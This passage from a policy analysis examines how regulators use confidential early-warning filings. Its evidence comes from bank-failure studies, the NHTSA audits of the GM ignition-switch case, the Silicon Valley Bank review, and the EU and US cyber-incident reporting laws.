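The members of the committee that sets interest rates did have access, and they appear to have used it. Peek and colleagues examined their votes from 1968 to 1994, though ratings were available only from 1978. As the share of assets in banks rated 5 rose from 0.3 to 1.9 percent, the chance that a member voted to raise rates fell from nearly 40 percent to under 10 percent, and the chance of a vote to cut them rose from under 5 percent to 23 percent. The pattern held when the researchers excluded the banking troubles of 1988 to 1991.

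Seventeen years of ratings contain only a few recessions, so the large inflation figure could depend heavily on one or two of them. All three economists worked at or with the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, at a time when bills in Congress would have taken bank supervision away from the Fed, and their results favoured the Fed's side. Still, the design mostly avoids the circularity in predicting failures that affects most of the other studies, because supervisors can bring about a bank's closure but have very little influence over next year's unemployment rate.

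Peek and colleagues also considered whether the Fed could rely only on ratings from another agency. They suspected that supervisors had been reluctant to give the largest banks a 5, the worst rating, and that some large banks rated 4 deserved it. Consistent with this, the share of assets in large banks rated 4 helped predict errors in the inflation forecasts, but not the unemployment forecasts. An outsider who received only the ratings could not tell which banks rated 4 deserved a 5. Any agency that receives filings second-hand, as the Office of Financial Research receives Form PF, faces the same difficulty.

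### What happens when someone checks

All these models assume that banks' accounts are roughly true. A bank has considerable freedom in its accounts because it must estimate how much of its lending it will never recover, and this estimate immediately reduces its profit and capital. Dahl, O'Keefe and Hanweck mention managers' incentives to put off recognising problem loans, and quote a warning that the figures are open to "misguided optimism or deliberate misrepresentation".

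In the invented model from earlier, the weak bank had 4 percent equity, 8 percent bad loans and a loss of 1 percent, which gave it an estimated 21 percent chance of failure. If its managers decide that half of the bad loans will recover, the bank will report 4 percent bad loans, no loss and 5 percent equity. Its score then improves to −1.9 and its estimated chance of failure drops to about 3 percent, although nothing about its borrowers has changed.

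*Supervising Failing Banks* has the best evidence on how often this happens. Banks can revise a call report after filing it, and between 2007 and 2023 they changed at least one line in almost 30 percent of reports. Most changes were minor. Banks revised equity in around 5 percent of reports and net income in 4.6 percent. But revisions to equity or income became much more likely in the month of an examination and just afterwards, and took about six months to return to their normal rate.

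Correia and colleagues studied banks that federal and state examiners visit in turn, and found that the banks revised their filings more often after federal visits. Federal examiners are stricter on average. If banks were simply saving up their paperwork until after an examination, it should make no difference which examiner came, because the banks know that long in advance. Costello, Granja and Weber had already reported in 2019 that banks with stricter supervisors were more likely to correct their filings. Correia and colleagues also cite research which found that banks in Italy reclassified more loans as bad after unexpected inspections.

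The direction of the corrections is more troubling. The table shows how likely banks within a year of failure were to revise each figure in the quarter after an examination.

| Figure | Revised down | Revised up |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | 30% | 2% |
| Net income | 27% | 7% |

The corrections to equity were fifteen times as likely to lower it as to raise it, whereas honest clerical mistakes should lead to corrections in both directions. Revisions after examinations can account for up to half of the fall in capital that failing banks reported over their last five years.

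This does not prove that the managers lied, because optimistic managers would file the same accounts as dishonest ones. There is also a selection effect, because a large downward correction lowers a bank's reported equity, which makes closure more likely. Heavily corrected banks are therefore bound to be common among those that failed. Correia and colleagues add that some of the corrections might eventually have come without an examination. Those corrections may still have come too late to give an agency early warning.

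The corrections also weaken the case for relying on public accounts alone. Those accounts predict failure well in part because examiners with private access have made banks correct them. Cole and Gunther noticed this in 1995, when they were surprised that fresh ratings predicted failure little better than their model did. Recent examinations had forced banks to admit losses, which then appeared in the call reports and improved the model's predictions. In a revised summary of their study, Correia and colleagues similarly say that supervision partly produces the hard information on which closures are based. If the examinations stopped, the public figures would probably become worse predictors within a few years.

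### When a stricter examiner arrives

Comparing banks under strict and lenient supervision is usually unfair, because supervisors are stricter with troubled banks. Correia and colleagues avoided this problem by studying banks on the alternating schedule during the 2008 financial crisis. Some happened to be due for a federal examiner early in the crisis, while otherwise similar banks were due for a state examiner. As the crisis grew, supervisors had too few staff and concentrated on the banks they had already marked as troubled, so the chance timing of an early examination could affect a bank's treatment for years.

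Banks that were assigned the stricter examiner admitted more losses and paid out much less in dividends. Their chance of failing during the crisis was 3.2 percentage points higher, nearly as large as the average failure rate of 3.4 percent for all banks in the sample. Those that failed did so about a year sooner and cost the deposit insurance fund less relative to their size. The drawback was that banks with the stricter examiner lent less in every category, including business loans, which had lower default rates in the crisis.

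Banks under stricter supervision reported less equity than similar banks, although they had probably kept more real capital by cutting dividends. An analyst comparing the reported figures would have wrongly identified the strictly supervised banks as the weaker ones. When firms differ in how honestly they report, a ranking by the risk reported in their filings can partly reflect those differences in honesty.

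The experiment covers only state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets. A very large bank with its own lawyers and modelling staff might resist an examiner more effectively, or it might find it harder to hide problems because examiners are there all the time.

### What these studies depend on

The banking studies are possible because so many banks have failed. Cole and Gunther say that a model like theirs typically needs 50 to 100 failures before it can make accurate forecasts. From the mid-1930s to the early 1980s, however, no more than 20 American banks failed in any one year, and in 1994 only 11 did. A researcher who began work in 1975 would have had to pool failures from many years and assume that banking had not changed in the meantime.

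The failures used to build a model also have to resemble the ones it is meant to predict. *Beyond CAMELS ratios* counts 556 failures of insured American banks and thrifts between 2002 and 2025, more than 90 percent of them with less than $10 billion in assets. It argues that models fitted to one wave of failures work poorly in the next, because the losses of 2008 to 2012 came from bad loans and those of 2023 from rising interest rates. Silicon Valley Bank, a large bank that collapsed in March 2023, had a satisfactory rating of 2. It counts as only one miss among around 550 failures in the statistics, but it was one of the failures supervisors most needed to foresee.

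The FDIC notes in its history of the crises of the 1980s and early 1990s that regulators had used computerised surveillance since 1975 but still seemed surprised by each new crisis.

Researchers also need an indicator that means the same thing from year to year, but the standards behind examiners' ratings shift somewhat. Krainer and Lopez's *Do Supervisory Rating Standards Change Over Time?* examines the ratings of bank holding companies from 1987 to 2004. Supervisors seem to have applied tougher standards between 1989 and 1992, then relaxed them as the economy recovered. Beyhaghi and colleagues find similar drift in later years. Compared with their prediction, ratings were 0.28 of a grade too lenient at one point in the 2008 crisis and 0.08 of a grade too harsh in 2014. This swing of 0.36 is larger than the average gap between a rating and the prediction.

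Beyhaghi and colleagues describe examiners as lenient in booms and strict after crises, but the most lenient ratings in their data came during the crisis itself. Examiners may have hesitated to give bad ratings when these would do the most damage, or the banks' finances may have deteriorated faster than examiners could reassess them. Either way, a rating of 2 in 2008 and a 2 in 2014 do not describe equally healthy companies, and a model that treats them as equal will be wrong about how ratings relate to health.

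None of this is available at first for a new kind of risk, and for advanced AI there are only a few frontier developers and no comparable series of failures. In such cases, bank supervisors have screened on a single ratio as a stopgap. They can flag every bank with, say, more than 30 percent of its loans in one industry as soon as somebody becomes worried about that industry, whereas a statistical model can't be fitted until enough banks have got into trouble. But until those banks get into trouble, nobody can say whether the right threshold was 30 percent or 60, or how many of the flagged banks are false alarms.

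## What audits and inquiries found about agencies' use of the reports

A model that correctly flags a weak bank is useful only if someone at the agency follows up. Most statistical studies can't show whether anyone did, because they only compare a firm's figures with what later happened to the firm. Auditors can find out, since they may read an agency's internal files and question its staff. The most detailed audits of this kind concern American carmakers.

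### What carmakers file

The Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation Act of 2000, known as the TREAD Act, told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to collect early signs of defects from manufacturers. A company that makes or sells at least 5,000 cars and light trucks a year in the United States must file every quarter. Part of the filing consists of counts, such as how many warranty claims the company paid for the brakes of each model. The rest concerns particular incidents. It includes copies of field reports, in which an employee or other representative of the company describes something that went wrong with a vehicle. (Reports from dealers go into the counts, but the company does not have to send copies.)

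The table draws on two NHTSA documents. *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2025) sets out which data are confidential, and *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023), a report to Congress, assesses how useful the data have been.

| Filing | Confidential as a class? | NHTSA's view of its usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of customer complaints and field reports | Yes | Among the least useful, and a heavy burden |
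| Counts of warranty claims | Yes | Worth keeping as counts |
| Copies of non-dealer field reports | Yes | Among the most useful |
| Claims over deaths and injuries | No, except part of the vehicle's identification number | Among the most useful |
| Claims over property damage | No | Among the most useful, but should arrive as individual incidents |

A carmaker can still ask NHTSA to keep a particular death, injury or damage claim secret. A claim over a death is an early warning only for other people who drive the same model.

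### Nobody checked the filings

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began a recall that eventually covered 8.7 million American vehicles. Their ignition switches could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, shutting down the engine and disabling the power steering, power brakes and air bags. By June 2015 GM's compensation fund had accepted 114 claims for deaths and 229 for injuries.

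The Secretary of Transportation asked the department's Office of Inspector General whether NHTSA had information about the switch before the recall. The agency had by then held such information for more than a decade. The office's audit, which it published in 2015 under the title *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns*, explains why NHTSA did so little with it.

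One reason was that NHTSA did not know whether the filings were complete or accurate. It had legal authority to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it, and the head of its defects office told the auditors that the office relied on the "honor system". Staff could also ask a company for the documents behind its counts. These requests fell from about 23 a year between 2006 and 2009 to about four a year between 2010 and 2014, because the staff's other work had grown.

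Even honest companies had trouble filing consistently, because the rules gave them only 24 codes for a vehicle that might have 15,000 components. If an air bag part inside a seat failed, a company could reasonably code the problem as air bags, seats or electrical system. When manufacturers asked which code to use, NHTSA let them decide. Three companies with the same fault could therefore report it under three different codes, and a trend that would be clear in the combined figures might not show up under any single code.

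NHTSA staff told the auditors that certain manufacturers avoided the word "fire" in field reports and wrote phrases such as "strange odor" instead, which kept the incidents out of the fire category. Goodhart's law predicts this kind of adjustment, since rewording a report is easier than fixing the defect.

Two NHTSA employees telephoned Honda in late 2011 or early 2012 about inconsistencies in its filings, and the company never fully explained them. NHTSA took no enforcement action until October 2014, when Honda itself admitted that it had failed to report about 1,700 claims of death or injury. Honda paid $70 million in penalties. NHTSA also discovered in November 2004 that a maker of recreational vehicles was not filing the required data, but did not open an investigation until almost ten years later.

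Self-regulatory bodies tell the SEC when a broker fails to file, but NHTSA had no similar second source. A low injury count in a quarter could therefore mean either that a car was safe or that its manufacturer had been careless in reporting injuries.

### What staff did with the ignition-switch reports

The auditors did not examine whether GM had disclosed everything it knew. But what GM did file was enough to identify the fault.

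In March 2005 GM sent NHTSA a field report by one of its employees, whose Chevrolet Cobalt had stalled on a highway when the driver's knee hit the key holder. The employee concluded that a slight knock to the key could easily shut off the engine. GM coded the report under engine and engine cooling. In May 2007 it filed a similar report about a Pontiac Solstice and coded it as electrical. A service bulletin about keys turning by accident was coded under steering.

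The most important document was a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash in a 2005 Cobalt. The trooper found that the ignition switch had been in the "accessory" position, which would have kept the air bags from deploying. The trooper also found five complaints on NHTSA's public website about Cobalt switches turning off while the car was moving. GM filed the crash as involving none of the listed components, but it gave NHTSA the trooper's report in June 2007.

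Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file that year, and neither recorded the trooper's explanation. One noticed the position of the switch but blamed the air bags' failure on the long delay between the car's first and last impacts. NHTSA's own crash investigators had also suggested the switch as a possible cause in an April 2007 report. The defects office told the auditors it had not reviewed that report.

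Still, the early-warning scheme did produce a warning in March 2007, when an analyst noticed a trend of air bags failing to deploy in Cobalts and referred it for further work. By September a colleague had proposed an investigation, citing 4 deaths, 11 injuries and 29 crashes in Cobalts and a similar car, the Saturn Ion. A panel of managers turned the proposal down in November without recording why. Staff later said the panel had believed that the drivers were not wearing seat belts and that the cars had left the road before crashing.

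A senior official who had missed the meeting wrote that the proposal looked like "one we want to jump on". The office assigned the screener who had written the proposal to watch for further cases. He left NHTSA in 2008, and his manager did not reassign the task.

Hindsight makes it easy to judge NHTSA's staff too harshly. Between 2003 and 2013 GM filed about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the recalled models, and the decisive ones stand out mainly because the defect is now known. NHTSA's air bag investigator had reasonably opposed the 2007 proposal because he had found that complaint rates for the Cobalt and Ion were similar to those for competing cars.

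In 2011 NHTSA ranked 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems. The Cobalt came 15th for complaints from the public, but fourth for deaths and second for injuries in the reports that manufacturers had to file. The compulsory filings therefore contained a signal that was largely absent from the voluntary complaints, but NHTSA still opened no investigation.

### Too few analysts, with the wrong tools

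Four people in the defects office handled early-warning data. The DOT Office of Inspector General reported that those who interpreted the statistical tests had no background in statistics, and that three screeners assigned to air bags had no training in air bags. One of the tests gave different results when staff ran it again on the same data. Its developer said this should not happen, but managers did not regard it as a problem.

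The auditors' main statistical criticism was that NHTSA had not worked out what its tests would show if no vehicle had a defect. As an invented example, suppose software checks 1,000 combinations of model and component each quarter and flags any count so high that chance would produce it only one time in 100. It would flag about ten combinations even if every car were sound. An analyst would need to know this to recognize that 30 flags are good reason to think some of the defects are real.

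A simpler failure came in 2012, when GM started sending most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's software for sorting field reports could not read. Over the next seven quarters, GM filed 13 air bag reports on Cobalts that the auditors thought might relate to the ignition switch. A compliance record would count all 13 as successful filings, but NHTSA staff read only one. Staff noticed the software problem only after the recall.

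Four of the eight screeners who could propose investigations said they were less likely to rely on early-warning data because it arrived quarterly and was often months old. They mainly used complaints from the public instead. One employee first screened these complaints, spending about half of each working day on roughly 330 of them and passing on around 10 percent. He passed on 3 percent of those about the recalled GM vehicles in the last year or so before the recall.

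### What changed after 2015

The 2015 audit made 17 recommendations, and NHTSA accepted all of them. In a letter to the Senate, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) reported that the agency had completed 12. NHTSA had given manufacturers a template for field reports, begun checking their filings each quarter against other safety data, and drawn up a training plan. Any issue that a manager left undecided for six weeks now went automatically onto the agenda of the next panel meeting. Managers also had to reassign any issue that a departing screener had been monitoring.

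Four of the five unfinished recommendations concerned the quality and analysis of early-warning data. The auditors had asked for criteria to decide when a test result was statistically significant, but NHTSA had concluded that its data could not support any. If NHTSA was right, better statisticians alone would not have solved the problem, because companies had assigned the codes too inconsistently for the counts to mean much.

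The next major audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety Defect Analysis* (2023), tested whether the new procedures worked in practice. It found that 26 of the 27 investigations it examined from 2018 and 2019 had missed the agency's time targets. Preliminary evaluations, the first stage of an investigation, had a target of 120 days but had been open for 617 days on average. The average was 296 days in a smaller sample from 2021, but this may not show improvement, because half of that sample was still open when the auditors counted and those cases had had less time to become late.

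The number of staff in the main defect divisions rose from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021, while the number of investigations stayed about the same. The office was supposed to use a priority score to decide what to investigate first, but 41 percent of its records on possible defects had no score, including some about fires and fuel leaks.

A legal deadline did not guarantee a timely response either. Anyone may petition NHTSA to investigate a suspected defect, and the agency must answer within 120 days, but one petitioner waited 331 days and another 695. Staff said one reason was that managers needed time to word refusals tactfully. NHTSA faces no consequences for answering late, whereas a broker that files late has broken a rule and may face a penalty.

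In its 2023 report to Congress, NHTSA proposed 24 changes to the data it collects. Some would replace counts of property damage claims and dealers' field reports with details of each incident, and another would make death and injury claims due monthly. The most ambitious would make manufacturers list, every two months, the safety problems they were evaluating internally. Such a list would be closer to a true early warning than anything in the present scheme, because a company may be examining a fault before anyone has made a claim about it. NHTSA expected that, without the list, its analysis of incidents would draw on less than 10 percent of companies' records.

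The carmakers' trade group, Auto Innovators, complained that NHTSA had listed its guiding principles without discussing how they applied to each proposal. In February 2025 NHTSA asked for permission to extend the existing collection without change, so manufacturers were still filing the counts that NHTSA had described as the least useful part.

### Known problems at Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve had closer access to Silicon Valley Bank than NHTSA had to any carmaker, because its examiners could question managers and read internal documents. The bank still failed in March 2023, and seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision.

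The review blamed the bank's board and managers for failing to manage their risks. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make the bank fix the weaknesses they identified. American Banker's *Fed's Barr* reports that supervisors had noted clear cases of mismanagement months before the collapse.

These findings call for different remedies. Supervisors who underestimate a problem need better analysis and perhaps more data, but those who recognise it and wait need pressure to act. Another filing from the bank would only have repeated what they already knew. The SEC had similarly delayed acting on troubled brokers in the late 1960s.

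Barr attributed the delay to a shift in supervisory policy that, he argued, had lowered standards and made supervision less effective. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, an anonymous post on bankregblog, described conclusions of this sort as the most interesting in the review and also "the most nebulous". An examiner who has learned that management dislikes confrontation may hold back without being ordered to, and a reviewer would then find little evidence of it in the files.

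The review also has the weakness of any self-assessment. It criticised the Fed's supervisors severely, but American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* objected that the review blamed the 2018 loosening of rules for midsize banks instead of inflation and the Fed's own tightening of financial conditions. Because the Fed also sets interest rates, it has some reason to prefer the first explanation. Both explanations could still be right, since the rule change could have weakened supervision while rising rates caused the losses.

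Only some of the reforms in Barr's covering letter were under way. An advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) noted that the letter described some that the Fed "has begun" and others that it "needs to" or "should" make.

It is harder to design a rule that makes a supervisor respond to problems with a bank's management than one that makes it respond to problems with an insurer's capital. A statute can't sensibly order the Fed to close a bank as soon as an examiner finds its management deficient. A weaker duty would fit better. By a fixed date, the supervisor would have to either escalate the problem or sign a written explanation for not doing so. NHTSA's six-week rule was such a duty, and the later audit suggests that this kind of duty works only if somebody outside the office checks compliance.

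### When a report counts as "used"

Most of the argument about banks' suspicious activity reports concerns how many are useful. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has surveyed law-enforcement officials who use the reports. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, surveyed banks in 2018. Investigators can say whether they used the reports, while banks can usually say only whether anyone contacted them afterwards, so the two surveys measure different things, although people often cite them against each other.

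Surveys of investigators and banks can give very different figures for how much the reports are used. In an invented example, banks file 10,000 reports, and 100 investigators have access to them. Over a year, 80 of the investigators search the database and find something helpful. Together they rely on 600 reports, and they ask the banks for more information about 300 of those. A survey of investigators would find that 80 percent of them used the reports, while a survey of banks would find that 3 percent of reports led to a follow-up. Both figures are correct, but neither gives the share of reports that helped an investigator, which is 6 percent.

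Follow-up contact can also understate use. A report may link a suspect to a second account, or contain enough detail that the investigator doesn't need to call. The bank would never learn that it had helped. But an investigator who does call may drop the case a week later, and the bank would still count the call as a follow-up.

The respondents also have different interests. Banks pay to prepare the reports, so they benefit if Congress believes most are wasted. Investigators get them free and have little reason to ask for fewer. A better test would trace what happened to a random sample of reports, including those nobody opened. Even that would miss some of their value, because a report that seems useless this year may matter when the same name comes up five years later.

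For an early-warning scheme, the important question is whether a report changed the agency's actions in time to prevent harm, which is narrower than whether staff used it. The two NHTSA employees who read the trooper's report in 2007 could have told a survey that they had used it, but it did not change what the agency did.

### Secrecy and the people at risk

A serious moral objection to confidential filing is that the people a report concerns are often the ones in danger, and secrecy denies them the chance to protect themselves. If the agency then does nothing, they are worse off than if the report had been public.

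The ignition switch is a strong example because the precautions were so simple. In November 2005 a Cobalt owner told NHTSA that a dealer had responded to the problem by taking a key off the key chain and advising him to watch the position of his knee. Other drivers could have taken the same precautions. But NHTSA adopted a rule in 2007 that makes field reports confidential as a class. An owner who searched its website in 2008 could have found other owners' complaints, as the trooper did, but not the reports in which GM's own employees described the fault.

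There was a similar complaint about medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed some manufacturers to report device problems in summary form, outside its public database. It ended the programme in 2019, after journalists revealed how many reports the public could not see. A surgeon who checked the database before choosing a device would have seen only part of its record without knowing how much was missing, and this false reassurance was worse than no information.

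Defenders of secrecy can reply that publication changes what people write. Some carmakers already wrote "strange odor" to keep reports out of a category that only regulators would examine. If customers and their lawyers could read every field report, employees would presumably write even less, and NHTSA would lose one of its most useful sources. Raw reports can also mislead readers. A model may draw many complaints only because it is popular, and a patient who reads about one frightening malfunction may refuse a device that would have helped.

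This reply is persuasive about raw reports, but it does not justify keeping a dangerous pattern secret once the agency has found one. The case for secrecy is also much stronger for bank runs than for product defects. Depositors who learn that a bank is weak may withdraw their money and cause the failure they fear, but telling drivers about a faulty switch does not make it more likely to slip. Lawmakers who copy financial confidentiality into another field need to show that publicity would make the danger worse there too.

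Secrecy can hide an agency's failures as well as a firm's. The consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2015) says it discovered in 2013 that two manufacturers had not filed some death and injury claims, and that it had to sue to find out how the government had responded. It summarized the response as "pretty much nothing". NHTSA could have disclosed how often it enforced the rule without revealing the contents of any field report.

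An outside auditor with full access can answer much of this objection while the filings stay confidential, provided the audit comes in time and examines the right things. The inspector general had already audited NHTSA's defects work in 2011, after the controversy over Toyotas that accelerated unexpectedly, and concluded that the agency had followed its established procedures. By then the trooper's report had been in NHTSA's files for four years. An audit that re-examined the evidence behind a few rejected proposals would have been more likely to find it than one that checked whether staff had followed procedure.

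### The missing successes

Inquiries give a biased picture of how well these schemes work, because hardly anyone commissions one after a success. If an agency receives 200 genuine warnings and acts in time on 190, the other ten may lead to disasters, and perhaps three of those to an inquiry. All three inquiries would then be about failures. The reports on General Motors and Silicon Valley Bank are good evidence of how an agency can mishandle a warning, but not of how often that happens.

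Recall figures may reflect some of the scheme's successes. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls but opened only 88 investigations. The DOT Office of Inspector General attributes part of this difference to carmakers that chose to recall vehicles after talking to NHTSA, before it opened a formal investigation. If early-warning reports prompted some of those conversations, the scheme may have prevented deaths that no inquiry will count. But manufacturers also recall vehicles because of their own testing, so the scheme can't be credited with all 966 recalls.

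NHTSA claims more directly that it has used early-warning data "to influence a significant number of recalls", but it gives no number and names no recall. The claim is plausible, since the agency's analysts did spot the air bag trend in 2007, but NHTSA was seeking permission to keep collecting the data and so had an interest in saying this. The reports and related filings take manufacturers only about 51,000 hours of work a year, so the scheme would not have to influence many recalls to be worthwhile.

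NHTSA could answer much of the question by recording which piece of information first alerted it to the fault behind each recall. It would then know how many cases began with a confidential field report and how many with a complaint already on its website.

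## What cyber-security law adds: warnings within a day

The quarterly data that carmakers send NHTSA are often months old. Cyber-attacks can spread between companies within hours, so cyber-security laws require a first report within about a day, when a firm may know little more than that something is wrong.

Cyber-security laws make warnings within a day workable by staging the reports. Under the European rules, a firm sends a short early warning, a fuller notification two days later, and a final report once it has investigated. Each filing has to contain only what the firm knows by then. An agency can therefore get both an early report and an accurate one, whereas the SEC had to trade speed against accuracy when it set a single deadline for hedge fund notices.

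Most of these filings concern an attack that has already harmed someone, but they are early warnings for everyone else who uses the same software or equipment.

### The NIS2 Directive

The EU's NIS2 Directive applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. They must report any "significant" incident, meaning one that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation or considerable damage to others. They must therefore report some events that have not yet done any harm.

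The organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. This warning covers little more than whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours, the organisation must give a first assessment of how bad the incident is, along with any technical traces that others could search for in their own systems. The final report, including the likely root cause, is due a month after that assessment. If the incident is still going on then, the organisation files a progress report instead and submits the final report later.

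These reports go to a national authority or to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a public body that helps organisations deal with attacks. NIS2 also requires the recipient to reply to an early warning within 24 hours, where possible, with initial feedback and, if the organisation asks for it, advice on how to respond. A hospital that reports an attack can therefore expect some help, rather than the closer surveillance a broker can expect after reporting low capital. This should make reporting more attractive, provided the response team has enough staff to answer.

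### One vulnerability, from first sign to final report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts a similar duty on companies that make digital products, including software. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report severe incidents that affect a product's security, and "actively exploited vulnerabilities". These are flaws for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used them to get into a system without the owner's permission. Companies do not have to report a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, as Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains.

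Suppose a Dutch company sells door-lock controllers in 12 EU countries. On Monday morning a customer complains that some of its doors have been unlocking at night. The cause could be a stolen password, so the company may make a prompt initial assessment before the reporting period starts. At 2 p.m. on Tuesday its engineers find commands in the log that only a flaw in the company's own software could explain. The company is now reasonably certain, so it is legally "aware".

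| Deadline | What the company knows | What it files |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 2 p.m. | Somebody is exploiting a flaw at one customer's site | Early warning: the product, and the countries where the company knows it is on sale |
| Friday, 2 p.m. | The attackers send a malformed login request over the internet | Notification: the general nature of the flaw and the attack, what the company has done, what users can do, and how sensitive the information is |
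| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | The cause, the number of customers affected, perhaps the attacker | Final report: severity, impact, anything known about the attacker, and details of the fix |

The company files with the Dutch response team because it makes its security decisions in the Netherlands. The EU's cyber-security agency, ENISA, normally receives a copy at the same time, and the Dutch team passes the report to its counterparts in the other 11 countries. The company must also tell affected customers, but it can leave out technical details that would help other attackers.

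The time limit runs from when the company becomes aware, so a company that finds out later can report later. Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* gives the example of a complaint that arrives at 4.30 p.m. on a Friday. If staff leave it over the weekend, a report on Monday may already be late. But if the complaint arrives on Friday night and nobody sees it, the time limit does not start to run, and the law does not require anyone to be on call. A company that pays for weekend staff may have to report a day or two before a competitor that doesn't.

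The last row of the table also has a gap. The deadline for the final report on a vulnerability depends on a fix or workaround, so the report may never fall due if the company produces neither.

### The reporting platform and the supermarket attacks

Manufacturers file through a single website, and ENISA opened a basic first version of it on the day the duty began. Companies have to type each notification into a web form because their own systems can't connect to the platform, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October, says the site is only in English. It also says manufacturers should wait if the site goes down, but can contact their national team directly if the matter is urgent.

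ENISA also admits that the site miscalculates the 72-hour deadline by setting it at 48 hours after the early warning arrives. If the Dutch company files its early warning at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, four hours after becoming aware, the site will show the next report as due at 6 p.m. on Thursday, 20 hours before the legal deadline. The error does not change anyone's duties, but the companies that file fastest are the most likely to get a false "overdue" alert.

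These are ordinary faults in new software, and ENISA says it will correct the counter. A more serious test came a month after the launch, on the night of 11 October, when attackers took over refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets and set some units to defrost continuously at 50°C. Martin (2026), in *EU cyber law won’t force fixes for fridge controllers hit in French attack*, reports that prosecutors put the number of victims at around 700, with losses estimated in the tens of millions of euros.

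The French authorities named controllers made by Danfoss and Copeland, many of them old models that no longer receive updates. ENISA told Martin that a manufacturer must still report attacks on such products but does not have to fix them. Danfoss had told customers a year earlier that it was ending all service for its old controllers, partly because if it kept supporting them, the law would require it to keep updating them. The law may have encouraged Danfoss to stop servicing controllers that shops were still using.

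ENISA would not say whether any manufacturer had reported the attacks, and it isn't clear that any had to report a vulnerability. Alliancy's *Cyber Resilience Act* notes that France's response team had not linked the break-ins to a specific flaw. Copeland acknowledged a flaw in a discontinued range, but some attackers may have logged in to controllers that shops had left open to the internet. Manufacturers also do not have to report exploitation they knew about before 11 September, and Danfoss had described earlier attacks on its controllers in Russia and Israel. A separate duty to report severe incidents might still have applied.

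On 1 and 2 November, similar attacks hit shops in other countries, at least nine of them according to Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe's Supermarkets*. The French alert, which named the equipment and advised operators not to expose it to the internet, had by then been public for three weeks, so a lack of information can't fully explain the attacks. Jones argues in *Cyber resilience reporting* that a manufacturer's warning protects a customer only if the customer knows which of its machines are affected and who is responsible for them. Jones works for a company that sells software for finding this out, but the November attacks are consistent with the argument.

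Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) reports a possible earlier sign. An early-warning scheme ought to pick up such probing, since it can come before any damage. But unsuccessful probing would not normally trigger a compulsory report. The Cyber Resilience Act allows voluntary reports of threats and near misses, but ENISA's platform cannot accept them yet.

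After two months, the public record can show that manufacturers are able to file, but not how many should have filed and didn't, or whether a report has prevented an attack. ENISA's first report on trends is not due until September 2028. Even the first year's figures may be a poor guide to later behaviour, because companies may not yet face fines for failing to report. The maximum fine for breaking the reporting duty is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but ComplexDiscovery points out that the article on penalties is not among those that took effect early. On that reading, no company can be fined under it before 11 December 2027. However, Mondaq's *It’s LIVE* (2026) says authorities can already enforce the duty.

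### The US act of 2022

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act requires the organisations it covers to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Both reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the organisation must update them as it learns more.

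Deciding whether an incident is "substantial" takes judgement, as does deciding whether a transaction is suspicious, but a company knows when it has paid a ransom. The duty to report ransom payments should therefore produce fewer needless reports than the duty to report substantial incidents.

Congress gave filers unusually broad protection. The reports are exempt from federal and state freedom-of-information laws, and filing one does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection. Nobody can sue a company for having filed. The act also bars regulators from punishing a company based on information they have only from its report, a limit that most financial filings lack.

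Suppose a water company reports that attackers got in through an account protected only by a password. A state regulator that sees the report can't use it to fine the company. But it can inspect the company, find the same account and impose a fine on that evidence. Similarly, customers who sue can't obtain the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, but they can demand the login records.

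If CISA suspects that a company has not reported an incident, it can ask the company for information and issue a subpoena if it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours. CISA may pass what it obtains by subpoena to prosecutors or regulators. In terms of the earlier formula, the act reduces what a company loses by reporting (*S*) and increases the penalty for concealment (*F*).

None of these duties was in force by mid-November 2026, because they depend on a final rule that CISA has yet to publish. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and two targets of its own. It sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the rule was still under review on 11 November and that its final terms were unknown. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*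 (2026) forecasts that it will take effect in early 2027.

The delay is partly due to the proposal's scope. It would cover about 316,000 organisations, and according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), commenters feared that its definition of an incident would flood CISA with unimportant reports. More than four years after Congress passed the act, there is no evidence on whether its protections make companies more candid.

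### Filings that an attacker could use

A leaked capital notice can start a run on a broker, but a leaked report on an unfixed flaw may tell readers how to attack everyone who has the product. In October 2023 more than 50 security specialists objected to a draft of the Cyber Resilience Act, warning that it would give dozens of government agencies an almost real-time list of unfixed flaws, which a thief could steal or an intelligence service could use.

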